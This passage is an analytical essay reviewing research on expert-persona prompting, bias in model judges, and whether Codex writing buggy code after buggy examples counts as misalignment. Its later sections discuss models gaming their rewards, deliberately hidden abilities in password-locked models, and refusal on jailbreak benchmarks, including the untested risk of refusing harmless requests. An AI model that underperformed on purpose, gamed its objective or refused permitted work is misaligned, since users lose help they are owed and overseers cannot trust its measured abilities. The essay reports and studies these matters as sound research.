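| No role (plain question) | 53.5 | 75.3 |

The mathematician and police officer personas scored practically the same, and both beat the plain question. So most of the gain seems to come from having some role and a short dialogue before the question, and relevant expertise adds a few points at most. Incompetence has a clearer effect, since both poor-student personas scored below the plain question on both benchmarks.

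The large gains also depended on the model. On last letters, where ChatGPT gained 60 points, Llama-2-70B-Chat gained 7 and Vicuna-33B gained 3.

### Twenty models and seven benchmarks

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, ran the broadest test in favour of personas, using five OpenAI models and fifteen open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They told each model that it was an expert in some role and should use that expertise to think step by step. They placed this instruction before the question, after it, or split around it.

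In one version of the method, the role came from a fixed list: mathematician, physicist, physician, scientist, literacy specialist, engineer, software developer and polymath. The researchers asked each open model 100 times which roles suited a benchmark, and tested the two it named most often. In the other version, the model could name any role, and they used its most frequent choice. They compared both versions with the question alone and with the question plus "Let's think step by step".

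According to Khan and colleagues, their method beat the better of these two baselines in about two-thirds of all pairings of a model with a benchmark, with gains of up to 44 points. The results vary enormously:

| Benchmark | Model | Plain | Step by step | Fixed role | Model's own role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA-RAT | Gemma3-12b | 20.9 | 23.2 | 67.3 | 58.7 |
| AQuA-RAT | GPT-4.1 | 80.3 | 67.7 | 82.7 | 68.5 |
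| GSM8K | GPT-4o-mini | 88.5 | 88.0 | 88.8 | same role |
| OpenBookQA | GPT-4.1 | 79.4 | 87.2 | 94.4 | 93.0 |
| OpenBookQA | Phi4-14b | 73.2 | 64.6 | 40.0 | 61.2 |
| OpenBookQA | Gemma2-9b | 88.6 | 47.6 | 36.8 | 33.6 |

AQuA is short for AQuA-RAT. On GSM8K, the fixed role's effect across the twenty models ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.1 points, relative to the better baseline. The largest loss with a fixed role was bigger than the largest gain. It was 52 points, for Gemma2-9b on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that need common knowledge.

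### Problems with the large gains and losses

Gemma3-12b made the 44-point gain on AQuA-RAT. Without a persona it scored 20.9%, about what random guessing among five options would give. The same model solved 86% of GSM8K. It also solved 86.1% of the algebra problems in MATH, a harder collection, without a persona and 86.6% with one. Khan and colleagues told the models what answer format to use on MATH but apparently not on AQuA-RAT. A program then searched each response for the first token that could be an answer, such as a capital letter from A to E, and marked the question wrong if it found none. Most likely, Gemma3 could already solve much of the algebra, and the persona prompt made its answers easier for the program to find.

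Other scores are too low to reflect the models' ability. With a polymath persona before the question, Phi4-14b scored 6.8% on OpenBookQA, where guessing would give 25%. GPT-4o scored 94.2% on a middle-school reading test with the mathematician sentence before the question, but 7.9% with that sentence split around the question. Unfinished runs or unreadable answers would explain these scores much better than a real loss of ability.

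The big losses are doubtful for similar reasons. Phi4-14b fell to 40% in the main results, but it scored 52.6% with another polymath prompt listed in the appendix. For Gemma2-9b, "Let's think step by step" alone cut the score from 88.6% to 47.6%. The model scored 88.8% when Khan and colleagues gave it a role without mentioning steps, so the persona itself did no harm there.

The smaller gains have a different weakness. For each model and benchmark, the researchers tested several persona prompts on the test questions and reported the best one. A few prompts will score well by luck, especially on AQuA-RAT, which has only 254 questions. If six prompts were equally good, with true accuracy around 80% and independent errors, the best of them would look about 3 points better than it was. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the researchers saved money by testing all eight roles on GPT-4o-mini and using only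 the best ones. They chose those roles on the same benchmarks, so this selection was not independent of the test either.

The best-scoring roles also don't fit well with the idea that personas bring out expertise. On AQuA-RAT's algebra problems, the best persona for GPT-4.1 was a literacy specialist, which scored 82.7%, but 69.3% when the persona sentence came after the question. The persona GPT-4.1 chose, a mathematics educator, scored 68.5%, well below the question with no persona. The mathematician persona did worse than the better baseline on all four of the other OpenAI models.

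The study tested three of its OpenAI models with all 24 combinations of role and position, so their results can be compared without selecting only the best combinations. The table shows how many of the 24 beat the better of the two baselines, counted from the study's appendix. StrategyQA questions require unstated intermediate steps, RACE-h and RACE-m are reading tests for high school and middle school, and TriviaQA is a trivia quiz.

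| Model | AQuA-RAT | GSM8K | OpenBookQA | StrategyQA | RACE-h | RACE-m | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 22 | 17 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 | 0 | 13 | 22 | 16 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Of 504 persona prompts, 186 (37%) beat the better of the two baselines. If all three prompts were equally good, the persona prompt would come first about a third of the time by chance. So on average across these models and tasks, naming an expert had almost no effect.

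### Effects that survive

The averages hide some real differences. GPT-4.1-nano gained on StrategyQA with 22 of its 24 persona prompts, and the average gain over all 24 was 3.6 points. The benchmark has 2,290 questions, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. The two prompts that failed both cast the model as a physician. GPT-4o-mini gained about 4 points on average on AQuA-RAT. The four prompts that failed there were all three mathematician prompts and one physicist prompt, so the gain apparently came from having a role rather than from mathematical expertise.

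The word "expert" itself may have a small effect. Khan and colleagues took the best persona prompt for each of six models on three benchmarks and changed one word. Replacing "expert" with "amateur" lowered the score in all 18 cases, which they see as confirmation that explicit expertise matters. But replacing it with "top", a near-synonym, also lowered the score in 16 of the 18. Any change to a prompt that won partly by luck would be expected to lower its score somewhat. Comparing "top" with "amateur" is fairer, since neither was picked for its score. "Amateur" scored lower than "top" in all 18 cases, typically by about one point. This agrees with the results for Kong and colleagues' math rookie and Salewski and colleagues' two-year-old. Models respond to the level of competence a prompt describes, and asking for less reliably gives worse answers.

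Unsuitable roles can also lower scores. Models told to answer as a poet, a comedian or a politician scored below the selected expert prompt in 51 of 54 comparisons, often by more than selection alone could explain. Some of these scores, such as 3.9% on AQuA-RAT for Gemma2-9b as a poet, again raise doubts about whether the answers were read correctly.

None of the models in these studies were trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The newest OpenAI model that Khan and colleagues tested dates from April 2025. They suggest that personas are still useful as a cheap alternative to reasoning models, but acknowledge that they did not test personas on them. If Kong and colleagues are right that role-play helps mainly by triggering step-by-step reasoning, it should help reasoning models least, because they already reason that way by default.

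## The case that personas change manner more than accuracy

The expert prompts that Khan and colleagues tested made almost no difference on average across three OpenAI models. Some researchers regard that as the usual result and think expert personas change the tone, length and layout of answers far more than their accuracy.

The question is still open. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), a paper on personas in code generation, describes their effect on performance as mixed and dependent on the task. But large experiments support the sceptics, who can also explain some of the positive results, since part of the evidence for personas is scores that one language model gave to another's writing.

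### 162 roles on factual questions

In a 2023 study, revised in 2024, Zheng and colleagues tested 162 roles. Of these, 112 were occupations, such as surgeon and shoemaker, and 50 were relationships, such as mother, boss and stranger. They gave 2,410 MMLU questions from 26 subjects to nine open models from four families (FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5). Each role appeared in four wordings: "You are a lawyer", "You are talking to a lawyer", and the same two with "Imagine" in front. In the control condition, the models received the question without a role.

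The researchers give role-by-role results for six of the models, which comes to 57,840 answers per role. To compare the roles, they fitted a mixed-effects regression, which here has the form

accuracy = a + b(role) + u(model) + error

The constant a is the accuracy with no role, and b(role) is how much a particular role raises or lowers it. The term u(model) accounts for some models being more accurate than others overall, so that the gap between a small model and a large one doesn't hide any difference between the lawyer and dentist roles.

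None of the 162 roles significantly improved accuracy. Most had no measurable effect on a given model, and some lowered accuracy, as the ecologist role did for Mistral. Harmful roles were more common for the large Llama-3-70B. No role had a significant effect on the Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters.

Prompting guides usually recommend a role from the same field as the question. Such roles were more accurate than roles from other fields by 0.004, or about four more correct answers per thousand, which no user would notice. Salewski and colleagues found a difference in the same direction for Vicuna. "You are talking to a lawyer" also worked slightly better than "You are a lawyer", which is odd if a role helps by giving the model a lawyer's knowledge.

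Zheng and colleagues then looked for features that might explain why some roles do better than others, such as how common the role's name is in books and how similar the prompt is in meaning to the question. Similarity was the best predictor, but its correlation with accuracy was 0.39 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and practically zero for the 72-billion-parameter one.

These results cover only multiple-choice questions, and the prompts told the chat models to reply with just the option number. A model that replies this way can't write out the step-by-step reasoning that Kong and colleagues credited for most of their gains from role-play.

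### Picking the best role in hindsight

Zheng and colleagues also calculated that accuracy would rise significantly if a model always received the best role for each question. They identified that role afterwards by checking which one had led to the right answer.

Choosing the best role for each question after seeing the answers would raise measured accuracy even if roles only reshuffled the model's guesses, so the gain isn't enough evidence that every question has a right expert. Suppose a model doesn't know an answer, and each role makes it pick one of four options at random. With one role, it is right 25% of the time. With ten roles, the chance that at least one picks the right option is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%, and with 162 it is practically certain. Real models often repeat the same wrong answer whatever the role, so this effect is smaller in practice.

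A better test is whether a helpful role can be chosen in advance. The researchers tried several methods on the largest model of each family. One picked the role whose prompt was closest in meaning to the question. Another used a small classifier to identify the question's field, then chose the role from that field with the best record on the training questions. The classifier identified the field correctly for 78.1% of the test questions. The researchers also trained a classifier to predict the successful roles directly. Most of the methods did only marginally better than picking a role at random, and for Qwen2.5-72B they did worse. Choosing by field should have worked if, for example, the surgeon role reliably improved answers to medical questions.

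### Better style, worse recall

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) argue in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that personas improve some kinds of answers and make others less accurate. They tested twelve personas on six open models, most with seven or eight billion parameters. Eight of the personas were experts, such as a mathematician, a software engineer and a humanities scholar. The other four, such as a critic and a safety monitor, described a way of behaving.

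Each persona came in three lengths. The shortest mathematician prompt was "You are a mathematician", and the longest was a paragraph of about 150 tokens that told the model to double-check every calculation and watch for sign errors. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026), a paper on personas in models trained with verifiable rewards, points out that most persona studies mix the persona with other detailed instructions, which makes it hard to tell what the persona alone contributes.

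Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest version of the persona and 66.3% with the longest, losses of roughly 500 and 740 correct answers out of 14,042 questions. Hu and colleagues gave the model five solved examples and the new question, then took whichever of the letters A to D had the highest probability as its answer, so the style of an answer could not affect the score.

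It is less clear that the model's recall got worse. Accuracy fell with matched experts for all five models in the paper's main table, but the drop ranged from 1.4 points for Mistral-7B to 22 points for Llama-3.1-8B. On social science questions, Llama dropped from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The persona there only described a helpful assistant, which the researchers used as a stand-in for a social science expert. That description is unlikely to have made the model forget most of its social science. The extra text probably distorted the probabilities it gave the answer letters in some way that has little to do with facts.

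Qwen's results have a similar problem. In the same table, its scores on science (68.3%) and humanities (63.6%) are identical with and without the matched expert, and the whole loss comes from the two subject groups that received the helpful-assistant text. The paper's prose reports losses in all four groups. The drop is also hard to reconcile with Zheng and colleagues' finding that none of 162 roles affected the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Qwen's default system prompt, which already calls it a helpful assistant and may have been present in their control condition, seems not to explain the discrepancy, since accuracy moved only from 71.7% to 71.3% when Hu and colleagues removed that line.

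They evaluated longer answers with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations in eight categories. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, scored each answer from 1 to 10. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores with the expert persona from each category's field.

| Category | No persona | Matched expert | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 7.20 | 7.30 | +0.10 |
| Roleplay | 7.55 | 7.65 | +0.10 |
| Reasoning | 7.30 | 7.70 | +0.40 |
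| Maths | 8.50 | 8.35 | −0.15 |
| Coding | 7.40 | 6.75 | −0.65 |
| Extraction | 6.15 | 6.35 | +0.20 |
| Science and engineering | 7.95 | 8.55 | +0.60 |
| Humanities | 8.40 | 7.55 | −0.85 |
| Average | 7.56 | 7.53 | −0.03 |

Scores rose in five categories and fell in three. In the main text of their paper, Hu and colleagues report a gain of 0.65 for extraction (pulling specified information out of a text) and a loss of only 0.20 for the humanities. These figures differ from those in their table, and they don't explain why.

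The individual changes are also uncertain, because each category has only ten questions and the margins of error are mostly around half a point. When asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3, Mistral-7B correctly answered 35/36 without a persona and scored 9. With a mathematician persona, it miscounted the outcomes and scored 1.5. A drop that large on one question lowers a ten-question average by 0.75, more than Qwen's whole loss in coding.

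Coding, maths and humanities scores fell for all three instruction-tuned models in the table. Mistral-7B showed none of the five gains, and its scores fell in every category. The coding result is the most awkward for supporters of personas, because the longest version of the coding prompt told the model to write code that is "correct first, clean second, and fast third".

The largest benefit came from the safety monitor persona. On JailbreakBench, a collection of prompts that try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, Qwen2.5-7B refused 53.2% without the persona and 70.9% with its longest version, a difference of 14 of the 79 prompts Hu and colleagues used. The persona told the model to keep "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content", which is close to a direct instruction to refuse. All three safety benchmarks consist of attacks or requests flagged as unsafe, so the experiment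 didn't test whether the model also started to refuse harmless requests.

### Why a persona might disturb recall

Hu and colleagues attribute this pattern to when a model learns each ability. It picks up facts and basic reasoning in pre-training, then learns in post-training to adopt a tone, follow a format, satisfy a rater's preferences and refuse harmful requests. A persona is an instruction, so it strengthens the habits learned in post-training. The researchers suggest a persona may also put the model in an "instruction-following mode" that interferes with recalling facts.

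Three of their findings fit this account. Longer personas lowered MMLU scores more and brought larger gains in safety and in several MT-Bench categories. Models with more training in following system prompts lost more on MMLU and refused more attacks. Two models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gave better reasoning, coding and science answers with nearly any persona, whatever its field, but no persona could make them refuse attacks. Hu and colleagues say the R1 training had emphasised long chains of reasoning and had wiped out the models' earlier safety training. If so, the personas could strengthen only habits that the models still had.

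But the researchers offer the instruction-following mode only as a possible explanation, and nobody observed one inside a model. They also seem to have sorted the tasks into types after seeing the scores. They list zero-shot reasoning among the abilities that come from pre-training, yet the reasoning category improved, which they attribute to its structured format. Personas affect the R1 models regardless of field, and the researchers acknowledge that they may help only by making the prompt longer. Nothing here shows that the pattern holds in much larger models.

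They used their account to build a system called PRISM, which adds a small trained component to a model and a switch that turns it on or off for each question. For Qwen2.5-7B, the switch turned the component on for about 6% of MMLU questions and for 73% to 78% of safety prompts. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%, and the average MT-Bench score rose from 7.56 to 7.76. So it seems possible to predict roughly which kinds of request will gain from a persona, even though Zheng and colleagues couldn't predict which role would help with a given factual question. The MT-Bench gain is modest, though, and was measured with the same judge on the same 80 conversations.

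### Expertise against clarity

Multiple-choice tests miss much of what people want from an expert. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each question with no role, as a general expert in the field ("You are an expert economist"), and with detailed role prompts chosen from a set of 38 by two methods. The simpler method picked the role closest in meaning to the question. The hybrid method shortlisted several close roles and had another model, Gemini Flash, choose among them.

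Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being told which prompt had produced it. Scores for four of the qualities appear here, with the average of all six.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Expertise depth | Safety | Clarity | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.69 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.63 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
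| Closest role | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.78 | 4.51 | 4.35 |
| Hybrid choice | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.81 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

The averages differ by at most 0.04, and the plain question scored highest. But every role prompt raised the expertise score and lowered the clarity score, and none improved accuracy. The answers with detailed roles were longer and had more caveats and specialist terms.

The best prompt also depended on the kind of question. For requests for advice, such as what to do about chest pain that had lasted three days, the hybrid method scored slightly higher than the plain question, 4.40 to 4.38. For requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, the plain question scored higher, 4.44 to 4.32. The hybrid method did best in medicine and psychology, and the plain question did best in the other four fields. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a good answer to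 a worried patient needs caution and structure, whereas a student mostly needs plain language.

The rise in perceived expertise is partly a result of the role prompts, which the researchers wrote to encourage specialist framing and professional terminology. The accuracy scores are also weaker evidence than an MMLU result, because they come from one model's judgement rather than a comparison with known answers. The researchers warn that this model may be biased towards long, structured or professional-sounding text, which would favour the personas.

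### When a judge rewards professional style

Many studies use a language model as judge because essays and advice have no answer key. If the judge likes a certain style, its score combines two things:

change in score = change in substance + (weight on style × change in style)

A persona that adds headings, caveats and technical terms would earn a higher score even if it corrected nothing. Hu and colleagues asked a model for an email requesting feedback on a financial report. Without a persona, the model wrote two plain sentences and scored 7. As a professional writer, it added a subject line, a greeting and three numbered points, and scored 9. These additions may improve an email, but the same habits would raise the score of an answer about history without making it more accurate.

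Hu and colleagues ran into the problem while building PRISM. At first they had each model rate its own answers, written with and without the persona, one at a time. Mistral-7B rated the mathematician's answers higher in 68 of 100 cases, but the mathematician persona cut its maths score on MT-Bench from 9.05 to 6.10. The model had been giving higher ratings to the persona's longer, step-by-step answers even when they were wrong. They then showed each model both answers side by side, in both orders, and counted a win for the persona only if it won both times.

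Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, measured how much style can outweigh facts. They had GPT-4 write deliberately flawed answers to 40 general questions, then edited the answers by hand. Judges compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings. When GPT-4 was the judge, answers of about 100 words with several minor factual errors scored 1206, while correct answers of about 50 words scored 1096. With that gap, the longer, faulty answer would win about 65% of the time. GPT-4 also rated fluent answers with several major errors (861) above accurate ones with the grammar mistakes of an intermediate learner (771).

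Human judges did not reliably favor accuracy. Crowd workers rated long answers with major errors, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day for stress, at 1025 and short correct ones at 970. Expert annotators rated the short correct answers much higher, at 1029 against 892 for the long flawed ones. Scoring accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, as Wu and Aji recommend, made GPT-4 a better judge of accuracy but did not clearly help the crowd workers.

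Judges have improved since 2023, but not in every respect. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five newer models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the models chose the markdown 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 53% for the fifth, GPT-4o, and 57% for two human annotators. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 also tended to choose padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards shorter ones. This is a small study by a single researcher, but it implies that a persona's score can depend on which judge a study uses.

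Other cues resemble expertise even more closely. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) cites earlier studies reporting that model judges favour an authoritative tone. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) warns that mentions of research, standards or named experts may raise a score even when they are irrelevant or invented. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites work reporting that fake references and rich formatting sway human judges too. A model playing a distinguished scholar is likely to produce these features.

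This bias mostly raises persona scores, so it casts more doubt on gains than on losses. It could be the only reason GPT-4 preferred the answers of Xu and colleagues' custom experts. A preference for professional style can't easily explain why coding scores fell in Hu and colleagues' tests, or why accuracy stayed flat in Xiao and colleagues' tests. But a judge that prefers short answers could have marked some personas down unfairly, and neither team tested its judge for this.

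Software can measure some changes in style without a judge. *CodePromptEval*, a code experiment reviewed in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), included a persona who "follows best coding practices for maintainability". Code written with this persona was less complex and set off fewer warnings from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for poor style, but it was correct slightly less often. Including worked examples in the prompt was among the changes that raised correctness most, but it also increased the number of warnings.

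## Whether a capable model that underperforms is misaligned

Codex wrote more bugs after faulty examples, and Chen and colleagues called this misalignment. People in AI safety mostly use this word for systems that pursue something other than what their users or developers want, and they also use it to describe the field's worst scenarios. So it isn't obvious that the word fits a model that only continued text.

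Chen and colleagues were looking for problems that would persist or get worse as models became more capable. These are likely to be the most serious in the long run, even if they do little harm at first. Most mistakes go away as models improve. A model that can't sort a list will probably manage it once it is larger or has had more training. But if a model knows how to sort a list and writes a faulty function to match the rest of the file, getting better at programming won't necessarily fix the problem.

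### The definition in the Codex paper

Chen and colleagues start from an informal idea called intent alignment, which says that a model is aligned with a user if and only if it intends to do what the user wants. They credit this definition to Paul Christiano (2018) and to Kenton and colleagues (2021). Because this definition depends on intention, an aligned system can still fail. A travel agent who books the wrong flight because of an error on the airline's website is trying to help, while one who knows which flight the customer wants and books another is not.

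The researchers admit that it is unclear in what sense a language model intends anything. They argue only that, given its training, "trying" to continue the prompt describes Codex better than "trying" to be helpful, and they keep the quotation marks. To get something an experiment could test, they replaced intention with conditions that are easier to observe. A model is intent misaligned if it gives output B when the user would prefer output A, and it is capable of both of the following:

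- giving A instead
- distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B

The first condition rules out cases of incompetence, and the second rules out cases of misunderstanding. For example, a model that can't tell a working programmer from a teacher who wants buggy code for a debugging exercise might give the programmer bugs by mistake.

Chen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task even if the ability is only latent. They give two signs of capability, either of which is enough. The first is that the model can be made to do the task with a better prompt, by fine-tuning it on much less data than pre-training used, by altering its internals, or by some other method that draws on abilities it already has. The second is that the model succeeds at a different task that requires the same ability. For example, a model that can add three-digit numbers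 can presumably add single digits.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for misalignment, so a model that passes the test could still be misaligned in a way the test doesn't detect. They don't require goals, plans or deception. The researchers don't claim to have settled the matter, and they joke in a footnote that the definition has problems "which this margin is too small to contain".

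In the Codex experiment, A is correct code and B is buggy code. The comment asking for correct code establishes what the user wants. Codex wrote better code after correct examples, so it was capable of better code. For the remaining condition, Chen and colleagues assume, without testing it, that Codex could easily be fine-tuned to detect the comment. This is the weakest step in the argument. Almost any model could be fine-tuned to detect a fixed phrase, so on this reading the condition rules out very few models. If the condition instead means that the model can work out what a user wants, the experiment doesn't show that Codex could.

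The definition is also demanding, because Chen and colleagues say a fully aligned code model would always write the best code it could. Codex fell short of this even with an ordinary prompt, since it wrote worse code with no examples than with correct ones. Any model is at least slightly misaligned in this sense if its users can find a better prompt, so the size of the shortfall is more informative than the label "misaligned."

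The proposed remedies fit this diagnosis. Developers could remove buggy code from the training data, fine-tune the model on bug-free code, or train it on human ratings. They could also label the training data by quality and give the model the "high quality" label whenever someone uses it. This label resembles an expert persona, except that the model would have learned what the label predicts by seeing it next to code of known quality during training. Nobody has arranged the training data so that "You are an expert programmer" comes before especially good code.

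### A model that follows its training objective

In July 2021, Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, summarised the Codex paper in issue 157 of the Alignment Newsletter. He praised the experiment for capturing what people expect from dangerously misaligned systems, which will "know" how to do what we want but won't be "motivated" to do it. A natural objection to calling Codex misaligned is that it did exactly what its developers trained it to do.

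A critic called Adam replied that this description assumed too much. He saw GPT-3 as something like a simulator of the processes that produce text, not as an agent with aims. Janus later took a similar view. Adam argued that such a model is behaving as intended when it continues buggy code with more buggy code, because it was trained to find the most probable continuation, not to work out what the user meant. He added that skilled GPT-3 users already know this and write their prompts accordingly.

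Shah answered that saying the model wasn't motivated to help doesn't imply that it was motivated to do something else. He said "know" doesn't imply an agent either, since it seems reasonable to say that Google Maps knows about traffic patterns. His main reply was that he cared whether the model solved his problem, not what its developers had trained it for. Safety researchers already had many examples of systems that earned high rewards in ways their designers didn't want, such as by exploiting a flaw in a game's scoring. Researchers call those systems misaligned even though they did what their training rewarded.

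Adam agreed about those examples and explained that he had taken "misalignment" to mean inner misalignment, a fault in what the model learned, when it ends up pursuing something other than its training objective. Outer misalignment is a fault in the objective itself, and Codex is an example. Its objective was to predict code from GitHub, and the careful-and-careless calculation shows that a perfect predictor would also write more bugs after buggy functions, so more successful training on the same objective would not remove the problem.

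An inner fault could produce the same buggy function. Suppose developers rewarded a model only for correct code, but every file it saw in training was clean. Writing correct code and matching the rest of the file would then earn the same reward, and the model might learn to match the file. It would do well until a user opened a file full of bugs. Because the objective was sound, developers could fix the problem by including buggy files in training. That alone would not help Codex, because its training data already contained plenty of buggy files and its objective rewarded matching them.

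The definition in the Codex paper covers both kinds of fault, because it refers only to what the model outputs and what it could have output. Adam suggested that the label had bothered him because anyone who knew how Codex worked would expect the behaviour, whereas most famous cases of systems gaming their rewards are surprising. Shah replied that obviousness doesn't settle whether a system is misaligned, since everyone would call a superintelligent paperclip maximiser misaligned even though it would obviously be bad.

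The main writer of the paper's appendix on alignment then joined the discussion and asked whether its wording had the same problem. Adam read the section and was satisfied. He liked that it counted a model as "capable" if some prompt gets it to do the task. He also said that Shah had changed his mind and that misalignment was the right term.

They still differed on how worrying the result was. Adam found it reassuring that a model might have no motivation of its own, since it would then have no motivation to do harm, and a user could redirect it by changing the prompt. Shah thought a capable system ought to have a motivation to help, though he wasn't very confident of this. They agreed that larger models might become agents or remain simulators, and that the difference would matter. Calling Codex misaligned doesn't settle that question, because the label describes wasted ability and applies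 whether or not there is an agent inside the model.

### Confusion as an excuse

Chen and colleagues think the most important rival explanation is a robustness failure, in which a model performs badly because its input is too unlike its training data. If the buggy functions confused Codex, it wasn't capable of writing good code after such a prompt, and the first condition for misalignment isn't met. They reply that such bugs are common on GitHub, which makes confusion less plausible but doesn't test for it directly.

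The meaning of "capable" is also unclear, since the definition lets an experimenter change the prompt to find out what a model can do. Read literally, it counts a model as misaligned for writing nonsense after a page of random characters, because the model writes sensibly after a clean prompt and the user would prefer sense. Hardly anyone would want that result, so the definition needs a way to exclude failures caused by confusion.

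Fine-tuning could test whether Codex can write good code with the buggy functions still in the prompt. If a little fine-tuning on buggy files paired with correct code closed the gap between its performance on buggy and clean prompts, that would suggest that Codex could have handled the buggy prompts all along. If closing the gap took a lot of fine-tuning, it would be more likely that the bugs had confused the model. Chen and colleagues didn't run this test.

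### Outputs, properties and competing preferences

In *Call for research on evaluating alignment* (2021), Beth Barnes, one of the Codex researchers, offered to fund people to measure misalignment in existing models. The post repeated the definition, and a commenter pointed out that it isn't clear what A and B stand for.

The two outputs being compared could be two specific programs, and a user could then say which is better overall. But the conditions for misalignment become very hard to meet. The model has to be able to write the exact program the user prefers, and it has to tell when the user wants that program rather than the other, though almost nobody who asks for a function has one specific program in mind.

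Alternatively, A and B could be general properties, such as "working code" and "buggy code". These are much easier to test, but users prefer working code only if everything else is equal. They may also want code that is short, clear, elegant and free of swearing. A model that writes a clear function with a rare bug, when it could have written a correct but unreadable one, may still have served the user as well as it could. To show misalignment, one would have to show that the model could have satisfied these preferences better overall, and that it understood how the user weighs them. The commenter thought the Codex example would probably meet this stricter standard.

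The reply accepted much of this. Its writer had been thinking of general properties because single examples are easy to cherry-pick. A model that guessed at random what users wanted would sometimes be right, and a researcher could present only those cases as evidence of understanding. The "all else being equal" condition was real but unlikely to change conclusions for the models of the time. Ideally, A would be the best answer according to the user and B would be any worse answer, but studying a narrower category such as correctness is simpler in practice.

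That is a reasonable compromise for code, since a function that returns the wrong result is seldom useful. It works less well for open-ended questions like those Xiao and colleagues used, where role prompts made answers more expert but less clear. Some users would prefer the more expert answer and others the clearer one. An assistant that gives the clearer answer by default is withholding a better one only if it can tell that this user wants the more expert one.

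Under this definition, persona research is relevant to alignment as well as to prompting. If "You are a lawyer" reliably made a chatbot more accurate on legal questions, its ordinary answers would be misaligned, because people who ask legal questions want correct answers. The large studies found no such reliable gain, so they provide little evidence that chatbots have knowledge they use only when given a job title.

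### Luck and latent ability

The case for calling an underperforming model misaligned depends largely on how a researcher shows that it could have answered better. The easiest method is to try many prompts and keep whichever one worked, but a success found this way may reflect luck rather than ability. The same problem arises when Zheng and colleagues pick the best role for each question in hindsight. Five independent random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer about 76% of the time.

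Choosing one prompt for a whole test is safer, but the best-scoring prompt will still look somewhat better than it is, like the best persona prompts that Khan and colleagues reported. Choosing the prompt on one set of problems and measuring it on another fixes this. The Codex comparison avoids the error because the researchers decided in advance which kinds of prompt to compare, rather than searching for the ones that did best.

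Sampling many programs raises the same issue. Codex-S, a version of Codex that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each. When it wrote 100 programs per problem and the researchers used the hidden tests to pick one that worked, it solved 77.5%. When they instead picked the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, without using the tests, it solved 44.5%.

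The rise from 37.7% to 44.5% uses only information that the model had, so it is good evidence of unused ability. The rest of the gain needed the answer key. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed about 39% of the time, but it would be odd to call the failed attempts a refusal to help. The case is less clear if the user also has tests and can let the model run them, because the model and the tests together can then do far more than one attempt shows.

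Fine-tuning has a different problem because it can teach a model new abilities. The definition therefore allows only fine-tuning on far less data than pre-training used. Codex's own training exceeds that limit. A GPT model of the same size, without training on code, solved almost none of HumanEval. Chen and colleagues then trained it on 100 billion tokens, mostly code, and it solved 28.8%. They found that starting from GPT was faster than training on the code from scratch but gave no better results. So the ability came from the new data and was not already present in GPT.

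Codex-S is a harder case because its extra training, which raised the score from 28.8% to 37.7%, may have brought out a skill Codex already had or taught it to solve that sort of problem. In the discussion under the *Call for research on evaluating alignment*, one person who replied conceded having no precise criterion for fine-tuning that is light enough to reveal knowledge without adding any. For prompts, a rough test is whether the added text would also help a competent person. A worked solution or a useful formula might well help, in which case the prompt has supplied information. A change of layout or an expert persona would not, so any improvement must come from what the model already knew.

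In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues tested the fine-tuning method on models with known hidden abilities. They trained language models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations, without the password, was often enough to recover the ability fully. It could also unlock other abilities behind the same password, and even behind different ones. When the researchers could grade answers but had no demonstrations, reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably.

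This is good support for treating light fine-tuning as a test of capability, since a handful of examples could hardly have taught the models everything they recovered. But if fine-tuning fails to recover an ability, that doesn't show the ability is missing, particularly when the model is better at the task than anyone who could write the demonstrations. The locks were also artificial, added by training shortly before, and an ability that a model fails to use for ordinary reasons may be easier or harder to recover.

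A commenter in the same discussion raised a more technical objection to the second sign of capability, success at a task that requires the ability. An outside observer can see that a model solves a task but not how, so the observer can't know that the model used a particular ability. The model might have computed something that implies the result of using that ability, without ever producing that result in a usable form. In that case, the commenter said, the model contains the information needed to use the ability but may not be able to use it.

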